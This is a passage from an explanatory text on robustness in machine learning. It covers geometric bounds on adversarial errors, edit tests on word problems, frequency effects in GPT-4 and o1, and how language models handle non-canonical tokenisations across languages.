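An older theorem in geometry, an isoperimetric inequality, guarantees that no other set of the same size has a greater average distance. The size of the cap determines $\alpha$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

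$$\mu = P(x_1 > \alpha/\sqrt{n}) \approx 1 - \Phi(\alpha), \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha \approx \Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

A typical point starts near $x_1 = 0$ and has to reach $x_1 = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$. Over such a short stretch the sphere is almost flat, so the distance is about $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$. Since the cap is the best arrangement, for any classifier

$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

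For 99.9 percent accuracy in 500 dimensions, $\Phi^{-1}(0.999)$ is 3.09 and $\sqrt{500}$ is 22.4, so the average distance to an error is at most about 0.14. Two random points $x$ and $x'$ are much further apart. Their squared distance is $1 + 1 - 2\,x \cdot x'$, and $x \cdot x'$ is close to zero in high dimensions, so their distance is about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Even if the errors are arranged to be as far away as possible, a typical point is about ten times closer to the nearest error than to another random point.

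The figure of 0.14 comes from the formula behind the curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot, because the published theorem gives only the order of magnitude, $O(\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n})$ for accuracy $p$. Their proof sketch has an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which would give 0.20, and it uses $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is negative for a small error rate. The geometry above doesn't need the extra factor, and the team found that the curve without it closely matched the distances to real caps, measured from a million sampled points.

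As the error rate falls, the limit on the average distance to the nearest error rises only slowly. At one error in ten million, it is still just 0.23. The team trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors in 20 million random test points. A search that stayed on the sphere nevertheless found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. They also trained 60 networks of three different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. On this dataset, the only way to move the errors further away is to have fewer of them. A simpler network, with a design suited to the problem and an unlimited supply of fresh data, eliminated them entirely by learning a perfect rule.

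Real images are less constrained. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1 percent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at a distance of only 1.3. Another team's network, trained on adversarial examples, had twice that error rate, but its nearest errors were reportedly at 5.0. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates that the geometry of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, would let an imperfect classifier withstand a standard pixel attack on more than 93 percent of images, but it does not build such a classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, therefore treats the sphere result as a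 warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

All these distances are measured in pixel space, so they include distances to images off the manifold. They show that test error doesn't determine robustness to pixel attacks, as Stutz and colleagues had also concluded. They don't settle whether the claim about on-manifold errors is true.

Errors off the data manifold may be ordinary errors on a different distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares adversarial attacks with random noise. If a linear classifier gets 1 percent of noisy versions of an image wrong, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value, it must misclassify some point at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.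 The neural networks tested in the paper came close to this relation. But noisy images are a shifted distribution, so the result links adversarial errors to errors under distribution shift and gives little evidence about errors inside the training distribution.

### Counting edits in text

A sentence can't move by 0.14, because the smallest possible edit changes a whole character or token.

Similar theorems exist for discrete data. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely. If a classifier gets 1 percent of these strings wrong, an adversary who can change about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits in each string can make it get half of them wrong. For 10,000 bits that means 117 changes, or about 1 percent of the string, but for 25 bits it means about six changes, or a quarter of the string, which is not a small edit.

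*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) extends this result to any distribution whose positions are independent, where a number of changes proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ can raise the error rate from 1 to 99 percent. Words in a text are not independent. For example, after "How many pencils does she have", the next word is very probably "left", and most random substitutions produce something nobody would write. Diochnos and colleagues warn that their bounds don't cover the distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest.

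The earlier calculation about slightly different versions of a question does work for text, because it needs no notion of distance. If a question has $m$ allowed edits and the model fails on each one independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If a model fails on 1 percent of edits and the failures are independent, the probability that it fails on at least one of 100 edits is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. The 1 percent error rate is enough to produce this result without any other defect in the model.

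Clustering can lower this share by a lot, since a model that misunderstands a question will probably fail on many versions of it. The average error rate is the same in every row of this table:

| Where the failures fall | Average failure rate | Questions with at least one failing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit of 1 question in 100, and none elsewhere | 1% | 1% |
| Only on 1 question in 10, where each edit fails independently 10% of the time | 1% | 10% |
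| Independently across all questions and edits | 1% | 63% |
| Exactly one of the 100 edits of every question | 1% | 100% |

Real language models seem to fall in the upper half of the table, since the study of edited French text found that most losses came from the quarter of questions where the model's preferred answer had the smallest lead. The last row is unrealistic, but it shows that independence is not the worst case. If the average is 1 percent, the worst case can be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent.

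### What an edit test adds

If failures after an edit are ordinary errors, an edit test doesn't reveal a separate defect. It reveals errors that were already part of the average. For one kind of edit this follows from the definitions. Suppose the questions come from the training distribution $P$, and the edit replaces a number with another one drawn at its natural frequency, so that the edited questions also follow $P$. Then

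$$R_{\text{avg}} = R_P$$

for every model, however brittle it is. Apart from sampling error, average accuracy can't fall. Individual answers can flip, but the gains and losses must balance.

A lower average score after such an edit therefore needs another explanation. The edited questions may not follow $P$, or the originals may have been unusually easy for the model because of contamination. The researchers may also have edited only the questions that the model answered correctly. In the earlier example, the model scored 90 out of 100 both before and after the edit, and 82 of its 90 originally correct answers stayed correct. A study that used only those 90 questions would report a drop from 100 to 91 percent.

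On this view, the remedy is better generalisation, and there is some evidence that training against these errors also improves generalisation. Stutz and colleagues found that training with on-manifold adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images, especially when training data were scarce. The benefit was smaller when their generative model was poor, but returned when they replaced the model with known transformations such as rotation. The standard defence, training against pixel attacks, is less suitable because, according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), it concentrates on changes that leave the manifold and neglects those that stay on it.

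Better generalisation can require much more training data, though. The curve classifier of Kindermans and Staats scored 89.35 percent when they trained it on about 33,000 images and 97.95 percent with about 2 million. Gaining the remaining 0.8 points took more than 30 times as many images again, even though the task had only two possible answers and perfect labels.

### A disagreement about facts or about emphasis

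People who consider in-distribution errors more serious reply that an average error rate doesn't show where errors fall or who can find them. Two tutoring programs might each get 1 percent of questions wrong, one at random and the other on every question from the one pupil in a hundred who writes in a particular dialect. That pupil can't use the second program, even though its average is the same.

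A model may also have many errors near the data that a particular search rarely finds. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, formally separates how much of the data lies near an error from whether a given procedure can reach that error. The curve experiment gives an example of how much the procedure matters. When Kindermans and Staats trained their classifier on noisy images, a directed search still found far more errors than random noise of the same size, even though they considered both kinds of altered image equally likely.

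Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. People who call the errors ordinary can accept that they cluster, that a determined user will find them sooner than random testing would, and that some do more harm than others. It is also possible to call the errors serious and accept that they count towards the test error and that more data would remove some of them.

Researchers disagree on one factual question, which is whether the held-out error rate predicts the number of nearby errors. In the spheres experiment, it very nearly does. Madan and colleagues' experiment with simple lists of numbers seems to show otherwise, since networks with nearly perfect accuracy differed widely in robustness depending on their initialisation. But the error rates of those networks may also have differed widely, since a network with 99.1 percent accuracy makes 90 times as many errors as one with 99.99 percent.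 To settle the question, researchers would have to compare networks with precisely measured, equal error rates.

The table above gives part of the answer for language models. No theorem relates a model's average error on text to the number of questions that have an edited version it gets wrong. A developer who regards all these errors as ordinary therefore still has to test edited questions to learn how the errors cluster.

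## The view that rarity in the training data explains the errors

On the rarity view, a language model's errors cluster on forms that were rare in its training data. Editing an input therefore hurts performance when it turns a common form into a rare one.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view. R. Thomas McCoy had also led the HANS study, which looked for failures among sentence pairs that were rare in one labelled dataset. The later paper applies similar reasoning to all of pretraining. It argues that a model answering a maths question is still predicting the next word, so its weaknesses should follow from what next-word prediction rewards.

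### Three predictions

McCoy and colleagues made three predictions about deterministic tasks, in which a fixed rule gives exactly one correct answer and probability ought to be irrelevant:

- Models do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of the same complexity.
- They do better when the correct answer is probable text.
- They do better when the input is probable text, but this matters less.

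The first prediction is about practice, since a model sees more examples of a common task. The second comes from Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model looks for the most probable output, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

For a deterministic task, the first factor on the right should be zero for every output except the correct one, which would make the second factor irrelevant. But a model that has learned the task imperfectly gives several outputs some chance of being right, and $P(\text{output})$ then helps decide between them.

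Suppose a model has to decode an enciphered sentence whose correct reading is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Because the model decodes the cipher imperfectly, the enciphered last word might favour "owl" over "own" by only 50 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times more probable than "owl" as the end of that sentence, the model will favour "own" by 20 to 1 overall. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models made this calculation, not that they actually make it.

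The second prediction therefore differs slightly from the rarity view set out at the start. A model can get an improbable answer wrong because it has trained on too little text of that kind, or because it is uncertain about the task and produces what people usually write. More training on the task would reduce the second kind of error even if improbable answers stayed just as rare.

### Estimating probability without the training data

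OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the two models in the study, so the team estimated how common a task is by counting mentions of it in C4 and the Pile, two public collections of mostly web text. They estimated the probability of a sentence with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

They built three sets of 100 sentences. The first set contained probable sentences from a news site. For the second, a language model replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled the words of the second set, leaving only the first and last in place. The average log probability under GPT-2 was −58 for the first set, −86 for the second and −145 for the third. After encipherment, the averages were nearly equal, at −303 to −307, so a difference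 in decoding accuracy between the sets is unlikely to come from the probability of the input.

Most of the ciphers were shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

These results are for GPT-4 as it was in June 2023:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or probable | Accuracy, rare or improbable |
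|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probability of the output | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the output | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | Probability of the output | 83% | 28% |
| Writing Pig Latin | Which variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Joining the first or the second letters of words | The task | 76% | 3% |
| Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | The task | 80% | 32% |
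| Encoding into rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Giving a public figure's birthday | How often people mention the name | 99% | 23% |

Shift ciphers show the effect of task frequency most clearly. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences correctly with a shift of one and 76 percent with a shift of three, but only 2 percent with a shift of two. A person who could decode the first two ciphers could surely decode the third. The web contains many more examples of shifts of one and three, because one is the obvious shift for explaining the idea and Julius Caesar used three. Accuracy doesn't always follow frequency, though, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of one or three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does.

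Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay". Its variants differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. The Pile contained 68 mentions of the variant with "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose with these counts, from 23 percent for "-hay" to 42 percent for "-way". When GPT-4 translated Pig Latin back into English, its accuracy did not differ significantly between variants, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

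The sorting experiment partly tests whether the rare tasks are simply harder. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 percent of the time in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, which suggests that sorting backwards is not much harder in itself, at least for numbers.

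In all these tests, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. When the team let them decode ciphers step by step, accuracy rose considerably, but common shifts and probable sentences were still easier.

### Why the answer's probability mattered more than the question's

The probability of the input had much less effect than that of the output. For GPT-4, it made a significant difference on only one of four text-manipulation tasks, encoding into rot-13. Accuracy on that task did not fall steadily as the input became less probable. It was 21 percent for probable sentences, 10 percent for the middle set and 11 percent for shuffled words.

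McCoy and colleagues had expected this. The probability of an output matters whenever the model is unsure of the answer, which is often, while the probability of an input matters mainly when the model must have learned something about that particular input. Birthdays are the extreme case, because no rule leads from a name to a date, so the fact must have been in the training data.

Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places, so applying it twice restores the original text. Encoding and decoding are therefore the same operation, and differ only in whether the English is the input or the output. With probable English sentences, GPT-4 scored 51 percent when the English was the output and 21 percent when it was the input. Reversing a list of words is also its own inverse, and the corresponding scores were 97 and 86 percent.

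### Edits that change the answer

If this account is right, edits that change the correct answer should often reduce accuracy more than edits that don't. A typo in Maya's problem makes the question less probable, but the answer is still 29. If she gives away 6 pencils instead of 7, the question is just as ordinary, but the answer becomes 30, a much more common number.

That difference did affect GPT-4 on a simpler task, counting. When it counted the words in a list, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number occurs in C4 (rank correlation 0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70). When it counted letters and other characters, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.76. A model can thus count 30 letters correctly but still answer "30" when there are 29.

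The team also changed one word in each of the 100 probable sentences to a similar word that was grammatical but unlikely there, such as "others" to "otters". They then enciphered the new sentences and asked the models to decode them. Both models produced the original, more probable word more often than the correct one. This is better evidence about ordinary edits than the 13 percent for shuffled sentences, because a sentence with one surprising word could easily be in the training data, while hardly anyone writes strings of shuffled words.

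Researchers who replace the numbers in word problems should therefore consider how rare both the questions and the answers are. Drawing new numbers uniformly from a range will probably produce more unusual answers than those in the original problems. Accuracy could then fall partly because the answers are rarer, even if the arithmetic is no harder.

Changing how a problem is written can lower a model's accuracy even when the answer stays the same. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 percent of the time when they were written in digits, but 17 percent when they were in words with alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD". With ordinary lower-case words it scored 39 percent, which was not significantly different from its score with digits. Alternating capitals are rare, but they probably also break the words into unusual tokens, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

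In another test, the model had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. It did better when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, perhaps because the calculation is common in that context and rare as plain algebra. However, it also did better when the prompt began with a sentence that added no information, so the familiar context was not the only thing that helped.

### A model trained to reason

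GPT-4 is an old model, and models that work through a problem before answering may not show these effects. OpenAI trained o1, its first such model, with reinforcement learning to produce a hidden chain of reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on the September 2024 preview version of o1.

Output probability still affected accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable outputs to 92 percent for the most probable. However, the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly vanished. For example, o1 scored 100 percent on joining the first letters of words and 99.9 percent on joining the second letters. GPT-4 had scored 3 percent on the second-letter task.

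McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder to find out whether the gaps had vanished because o1 no longer had the weakness or because the tests had become too easy to reveal it. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, and it again sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse order. They also compared shifts of 13 and 12. o1 did about equally well on both with probable sentences, but with less probable ones it did better on 13, the common shift.

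OpenAI doesn't show users o1's hidden reasoning but does report how many tokens it contains, which gave the researchers another measure. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. In two of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 used more tokens on the rare task but didn't make more errors. In one of these pairs, it used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, with almost identical accuracy. The other three pairs showed almost no difference in tokens.

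These results weaken the view that rarity explains reasoning models' errors, though not the view that rarity makes tasks harder for them. The results are also two years old. Since o1 was already close to perfect on several of the original tasks, testing a current model would probably require even harder versions.

### Rewriting questions in commoner words

The cipher experiments mostly changed the task or the answer. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) changed only the wording of the question. It claims that when two wordings have the same meaning, a language model will do better with the one whose words are more frequent.

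To test this view, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite each question in 20 ways, ten with rarer words and ten with more common ones. They kept the rewrite with the lowest frequency and the one with the highest. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics then compared both with the original, and a question was kept only if all three were sure that the meaning was the same. This check removed 44 percent of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, leaving 738.

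The frequency of a sentence $x$ with $K$ words is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its words:

$$\text{sfreq}(x) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \text{wfreq}(x_k)\right)^{1/K}$$

A sentence's frequency score does not depend on word order. Replacing one word with another that is 100 times as frequent multiplies a four-word sentence's score by $100^{1/4}$, or 3.2, but a 25-word sentence's score by only 1.2. GSM8K rewrites averaged about 25 words, so a large difference in score requires changing many words.

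All three models in the main comparison solved more problems in the commoner wording:

| Model | Rarer wording | Commoner wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80.49% | 88.75% |

The gap did not shrink with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, it was 5.2 points for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) and 7.6 points for the largest (72 billion). On questions that test common sense, the gain was smaller, around 2 points for each of the three models in the table.

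Wording has a large effect here, even though input probability had little effect on GPT-4 in the cipher tests. This may be because a model solving a word problem writes out its working, which tends to borrow words from the question. An unusually worded question can therefore lead to unusually worded working, which makes the output less probable too, even though the final number is the same.

### Is it rarity or difficulty?

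The frequencies in *Adam's Law* come from a general word list, not from any model's training data. Lu and colleagues partly make up for this by having a model continue stories and counting the words it uses, which should reflect its training data. But a list of single words doesn't measure how often a whole phrase occurs, or how often it occurs in arithmetic problems. For example, "parts with" consists of two very common words but is a less common way to say "gives away".

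A more serious problem is that the rare versions were also meant to be more difficult. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to use "less common, more complex words" in one version and "more common, simpler words" in the other. By a standard reading-level formula, the rarer maths questions required 6.4 years of schooling and the more common ones 4.4. Lu and colleagues answer that reading level and sentence structure are only weakly correlated with frequency. For translation, they also compared pairs whose sentences had equally deep grammatical structure, and the more common wording still produced better results. That check doesn't control for how difficult the words are, and they didn't repeat it for the maths questions.

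Rare synonyms can also change the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the original sentence has "severe child abuse or trauma" and the rare version has "intense child exploitation or mental harm", which means something different. This matters especially for translation, where more common wording improved DeepSeek-V3's score on 99 of 100 languages by one measure. That measure compares each output with a reference translation of the original sentence, so if the rare version has "cinematic production" where the original had "movie", a model that translates it faithfully will lose points.

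The maths result compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original question. The eight-point gap could therefore arise because strained wording lowers accuracy, even if making an ordinary question more common doesn't raise it. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rarer version, it solved the more common one. For DeepSeek-V3, that would mean the more common wording gained 59 correct answers and lost none. Rewording usually changes some answers in each direction, partly by chance, so a result this one-sided needs replication.

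The paper also offers a proof, but of a narrower claim. Let $\ell(x)$ be the model's average loss per word on the question itself. Then

$$\ell(x) = -\ln \text{sfreq}(x) + \delta_x + \eta_x$$

where $\delta_x$ reflects the model's errors about how frequent each word is overall, and $\eta_x$ reflects how much the surrounding words change its probability. The commoner wording is certain to have the lower loss only if the difference in $\ln \text{sfreq}$ between the two versions exceeds the combined limits on these terms for both. In a 25-word sentence, one word that is 100 times rarer changes $\ln \text{sfreq}$ by 0.18. Context usually changes the probability of words by far more than that, as with "left" after "How many pencils does she have", so the guarantee will seldom apply. Lu and colleagues point out that the result can hold without it. They also accept that a lower loss on the question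 doesn't prove that the answer will be better.

### Counting terms in pretraining text

Razeghi and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2022 by counting how often numbers appear in text that models train on. According to McCoy and colleagues' summary, models were much more accurate on arithmetic and similar questions when the numbers in the question were common in pretraining text. This appears to be a strong effect of input probability, though some of it may come from the output, since rare numbers in a question usually lead to a rare answer. Large numbers also tend to be rarer than small ones and harder to work with.

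*Embers of Autoregression* uses a counting experiment to separate rarity from size. The researchers picked numbers up to 100 that were at least twice as frequent as a close neighbour, and compared each with the numbers one and two places to either side. The two groups had the same average size, yet the models were much more accurate when the correct count was a common number. But common numbers also differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as being round. To show that exposure itself is the cause, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the errors change.

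Exposure to the exact form can't be all that matters. McCoy and colleagues invented a code called Boar Etruscan, which works like Pig Latin but adds "-uv" instead of "-ay". GPT-4 had presumably never seen it, but still wrote 13 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 39 percent for Pig Latin. It scored only 2 percent on the shift of two, which people occasionally use. Training on Pig Latin evidently carried over to Boar Etruscan, while training on shifts of one and three did not carry over to two. The frequency of a form can't be used to predict which other forms a model will treat as similar, so the hardest test for the rarity view is forms the model has never seen, such as non-canonical tokenisations.

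## The view that models also handle forms they have never seen

Non-canonical tokenisations are a clean test of the rarity view. Splitting a question into different tokens leaves its text and correct answer unchanged, but produces a sequence that the model has normally never received. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this often causes surprisingly little failure. If a model needed exposure to a form to handle it, the failure should be widespread.

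### Why each string normally has only one split

Most current language models use a tokeniser based on byte-pair encoding. To build one, a program breaks a large collection of text into bytes, which for English means single characters. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. To tokenise a new text, the program splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. No step is random, so a given string always produces the same tokens.

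Suppose a small tokeniser has learned six merges, which produce "en", "pen", "il", "cil", "pencil" and "pencils", in that order. It will always turn the word "pencils" into one token. But its vocabulary still contains the single letters and the intermediate pieces, and they can spell the word in ten other ways. Here are two of them beside the canonical split:

| Tokenisation | Tokens | Number of tokens |
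|---|---|---|
| Canonical | pencils | 1 |
| Random | p · en · cil · s | 4 |
| By character | p · e · n · c · i · l · s | 7 |

The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each word in a ten-word sentence can be split in 11 ways, the sentence has 11<sup>10</sup> possible splits, or about 26 billion.

In ordinary training, the model receives only the canonical split. However, some researchers deliberately train on varied splits, and Zheng and colleagues mention that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 randomly broke up some tokens made of several punctuation marks. Even without such training, only the combination of "pen" and "s" is new to the model, because each piece also occurs in other training text.

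### Accuracy after resplitting

Zheng's team split the questions of 20 benchmarks into different tokens and gave them to three instruction-tuned models. For the random splits, they made every way of dividing a token equally likely. Their program chooses each piece with a probability proportional to the number of ways to split the rest of the word. In the "pencils" example, it would start with "p" 6/11 of the time, "pen" 3/11, and "pencil" or the whole word 1/11 each.

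The table shows how much of its canonical score each model retained, averaged over the benchmarks, and its accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Retained, random splits | Retained, character splits | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
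| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

A model that solves two thirds of arithmetic problems when given them one letter at a time clearly doesn't depend on having seen that form. But the models still perform worse on it, and OLMo-2 performs much worse.

Retention also overstates robustness on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 36.4 percent with character splits. The model retained 43 percent of its score but only about 19 percent of its advantage over guessing.

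Accuracy generally fell further as the splits became finer, and the more accurate models lost less. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found the same pattern within families of models. With text split into characters, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points respectively on ARC-Easy. But Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points and fell to about the level of guessing, so size is not the only factor.

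All these models are small and have public weights. Commercial services generally accept text and tokenise it themselves, so outsiders can't run the same experiment on the strongest models.

### Unseen splits that improved accuracy

On some tasks, Llama-3.1-8B did better when text was split into tokens in a way it had never seen. Splitting the text into single characters raised its accuracy from 66.5 to 73.5 percent at counting letters, from 49.7 to 57.4 percent at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6 to 82.9 percent at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Counting the letters in a word is presumably easier when each letter is a separate token.

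The largest gain was in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Zheng and colleagues achieved this by grouping digits in threes from the right, not by splitting the numbers into single digits. Llama's tokeniser groups from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849 · 207 · 991 · 3. Grouping from the right gives 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, where the groups stand for billions, millions, thousands and ones.

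A simple rarity view doesn't easily explain this result, because the unseen form nearly doubled accuracy. However, the groups of digits are familiar, because numbers written with commas, such as 8,492,079,913, contain the same groups and are common in ordinary text.

### Understanding a prompt without imitating it

The models in these tests had all been post-trained. Base models, which have only been pretrained, did much worse when Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into characters. The team scored each response by the share of its words that were among the 10,000 most common in English, and no base model scored above 0.317. One base model, when asked for a recipe, began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear", which is badly misspelt but shows that it had partly understood the request.

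Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both understand the resplit text but treat it as misspelt. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user writes.

Two small tests support this account. When the team asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words split into characters, the base version succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent. The prompt also told the models to correct any typos, so the test shows that they could recover the word, but not that they recognised it as correctly spelt. In the other test, the models saw a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word split into characters, and had to say which was misspelt. They scored 48.2 and 55.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. This suggests that they confuse character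 splits with spelling errors, but models that were bad at spotting misspellings would get the same result. A control with both words split canonically could rule that out.

To find out which part of post-training matters, the team compared OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 models after each stage. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and responses, and changed one aspect of the training at a time:

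| Change to fine-tuning | Result with character splits |
|---|---|
| None | Fluent; spelling score 0.786 |
| Train the model to predict the instruction as well as the response | Still fluent |
| Replace the chat format with the labels "Question" and "Answer" | Still fluent |
| Remove all labels and join the instruction directly to the response | Incoherent; spelling score 0.070 |
| Discard the instructions, cut each response in two and put the halves in the chat format | Incoherent; spelling score 0.181 |

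The second row shows that the robustness doesn't depend on the usual fine-tuning practice of excluding the instruction from the loss. The third shows that the special chat format isn't necessary. The last two show that robustness requires both a marked boundary and training examples in which the text after the boundary answers the text before it instead of continuing it. Labels alone are not enough, since the base models failed even with "Question" and "Answer" in their prompts.

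This is good evidence about why instruction-tuned models write fluently after a resplit prompt, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning teaches them to understand such a prompt. The ablations also used a single one-billion-parameter model and measured the quality of its writing, not whether its answers were correct.

### How the tolerance grows during training

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, traced this understanding to pretraining. They tested whether checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2-7B's training could use a resplit passage to predict the same passage in its canonical form. The prompt contained the resplit copy, a statement that the two texts were identical, and then the canonical text.

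Without the resplit copy, the instruction-tuned model's average loss was about 2.5 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8 percent for the correct next token. With the copy, the loss fell to about 0.06, or a probability of 94 percent. The model had evidently matched the new token sequence to the familiar one. The pretraining checkpoints had much higher losses even with the copy, but the copy helped more as training went on.

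The team also compared the model's internal states. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. Jain and colleagues recorded the hidden state $h_\ell$ of the last token in a programming prompt at layer $\ell$, resplit the prompt, and calculated the displacement

$$x_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{resplit}} - h_\ell^{\text{canonical}}$$

They did this for many resplits of each prompt. The average displacement shows whether resplitting pushes the state in a consistent direction, and the variance shows how much the displacement differs between resplits. Both shrank considerably during pretraining but did not reach zero, except for the average displacement in the last layer, which grew. Typos followed a similar pattern, as we would expect if the model learns to handle resplits and typos similarly.

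Some of the changes in distance in this comparison may reflect changes in the overall size of the hidden states, because the last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step. Typos also complicate the comparison because they usually change a word's tokenisation as well as its spelling. To separate the effects of spelling and tokenisation, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) pairs each misspelt word with a correctly spelt one split into the same number of tokens. For example, it pairs "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", with "young" split into "y" and "oung".

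On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, OLMo-2's success with resplit prompts rose gradually during pretraining and then sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Its success with canonical prompts rose at the same points. The jump at fine-tuning is consistent with Zheng's account, but it could also have happened because the model got better at the tasks. Jain and colleagues say they don't know why the two improved together.

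The model solved more tasks when prompts contained typos than when they were resplit into non-canonical tokens. The rarity view would predict this, because typos are common on the web and non-canonical tokenisations never occur. But the typos were also milder edits. They replaced or doubled one letter in a token, while resplitting could break the same token into many pieces.

### Differences between languages

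The early results were mostly for English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. Relative to canonical tokenization, random splits lowered average accuracy by 23.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 percent for Gemma-3-12B. Character splits lowered it by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 percent, respectively. English was among the most robust languages, while accuracy fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

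Models aren't exposed to non-canonical splits in any language, so exposure to the splits can't explain these differences. Exposure to the language might, because English makes up much of the usual training data and a model can more easily recognise a broken-up word if the word appeared often in its training data.

Ghosh and Jyothi emphasise a related factor, fragmentation, which is the average number of tokens per word under the canonical split. In English, models were less likely to answer a resplit question correctly if its words were more fragmented, even after controlling for whether they had answered the original correctly. One extra token per word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.33. The effect was similar for Chinese (0.38) but weaker for Basque and Italian (about 0.87). Since byte-pair encoding keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones, fragmentation is also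 partly a measure of rarity. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the amount of training data.

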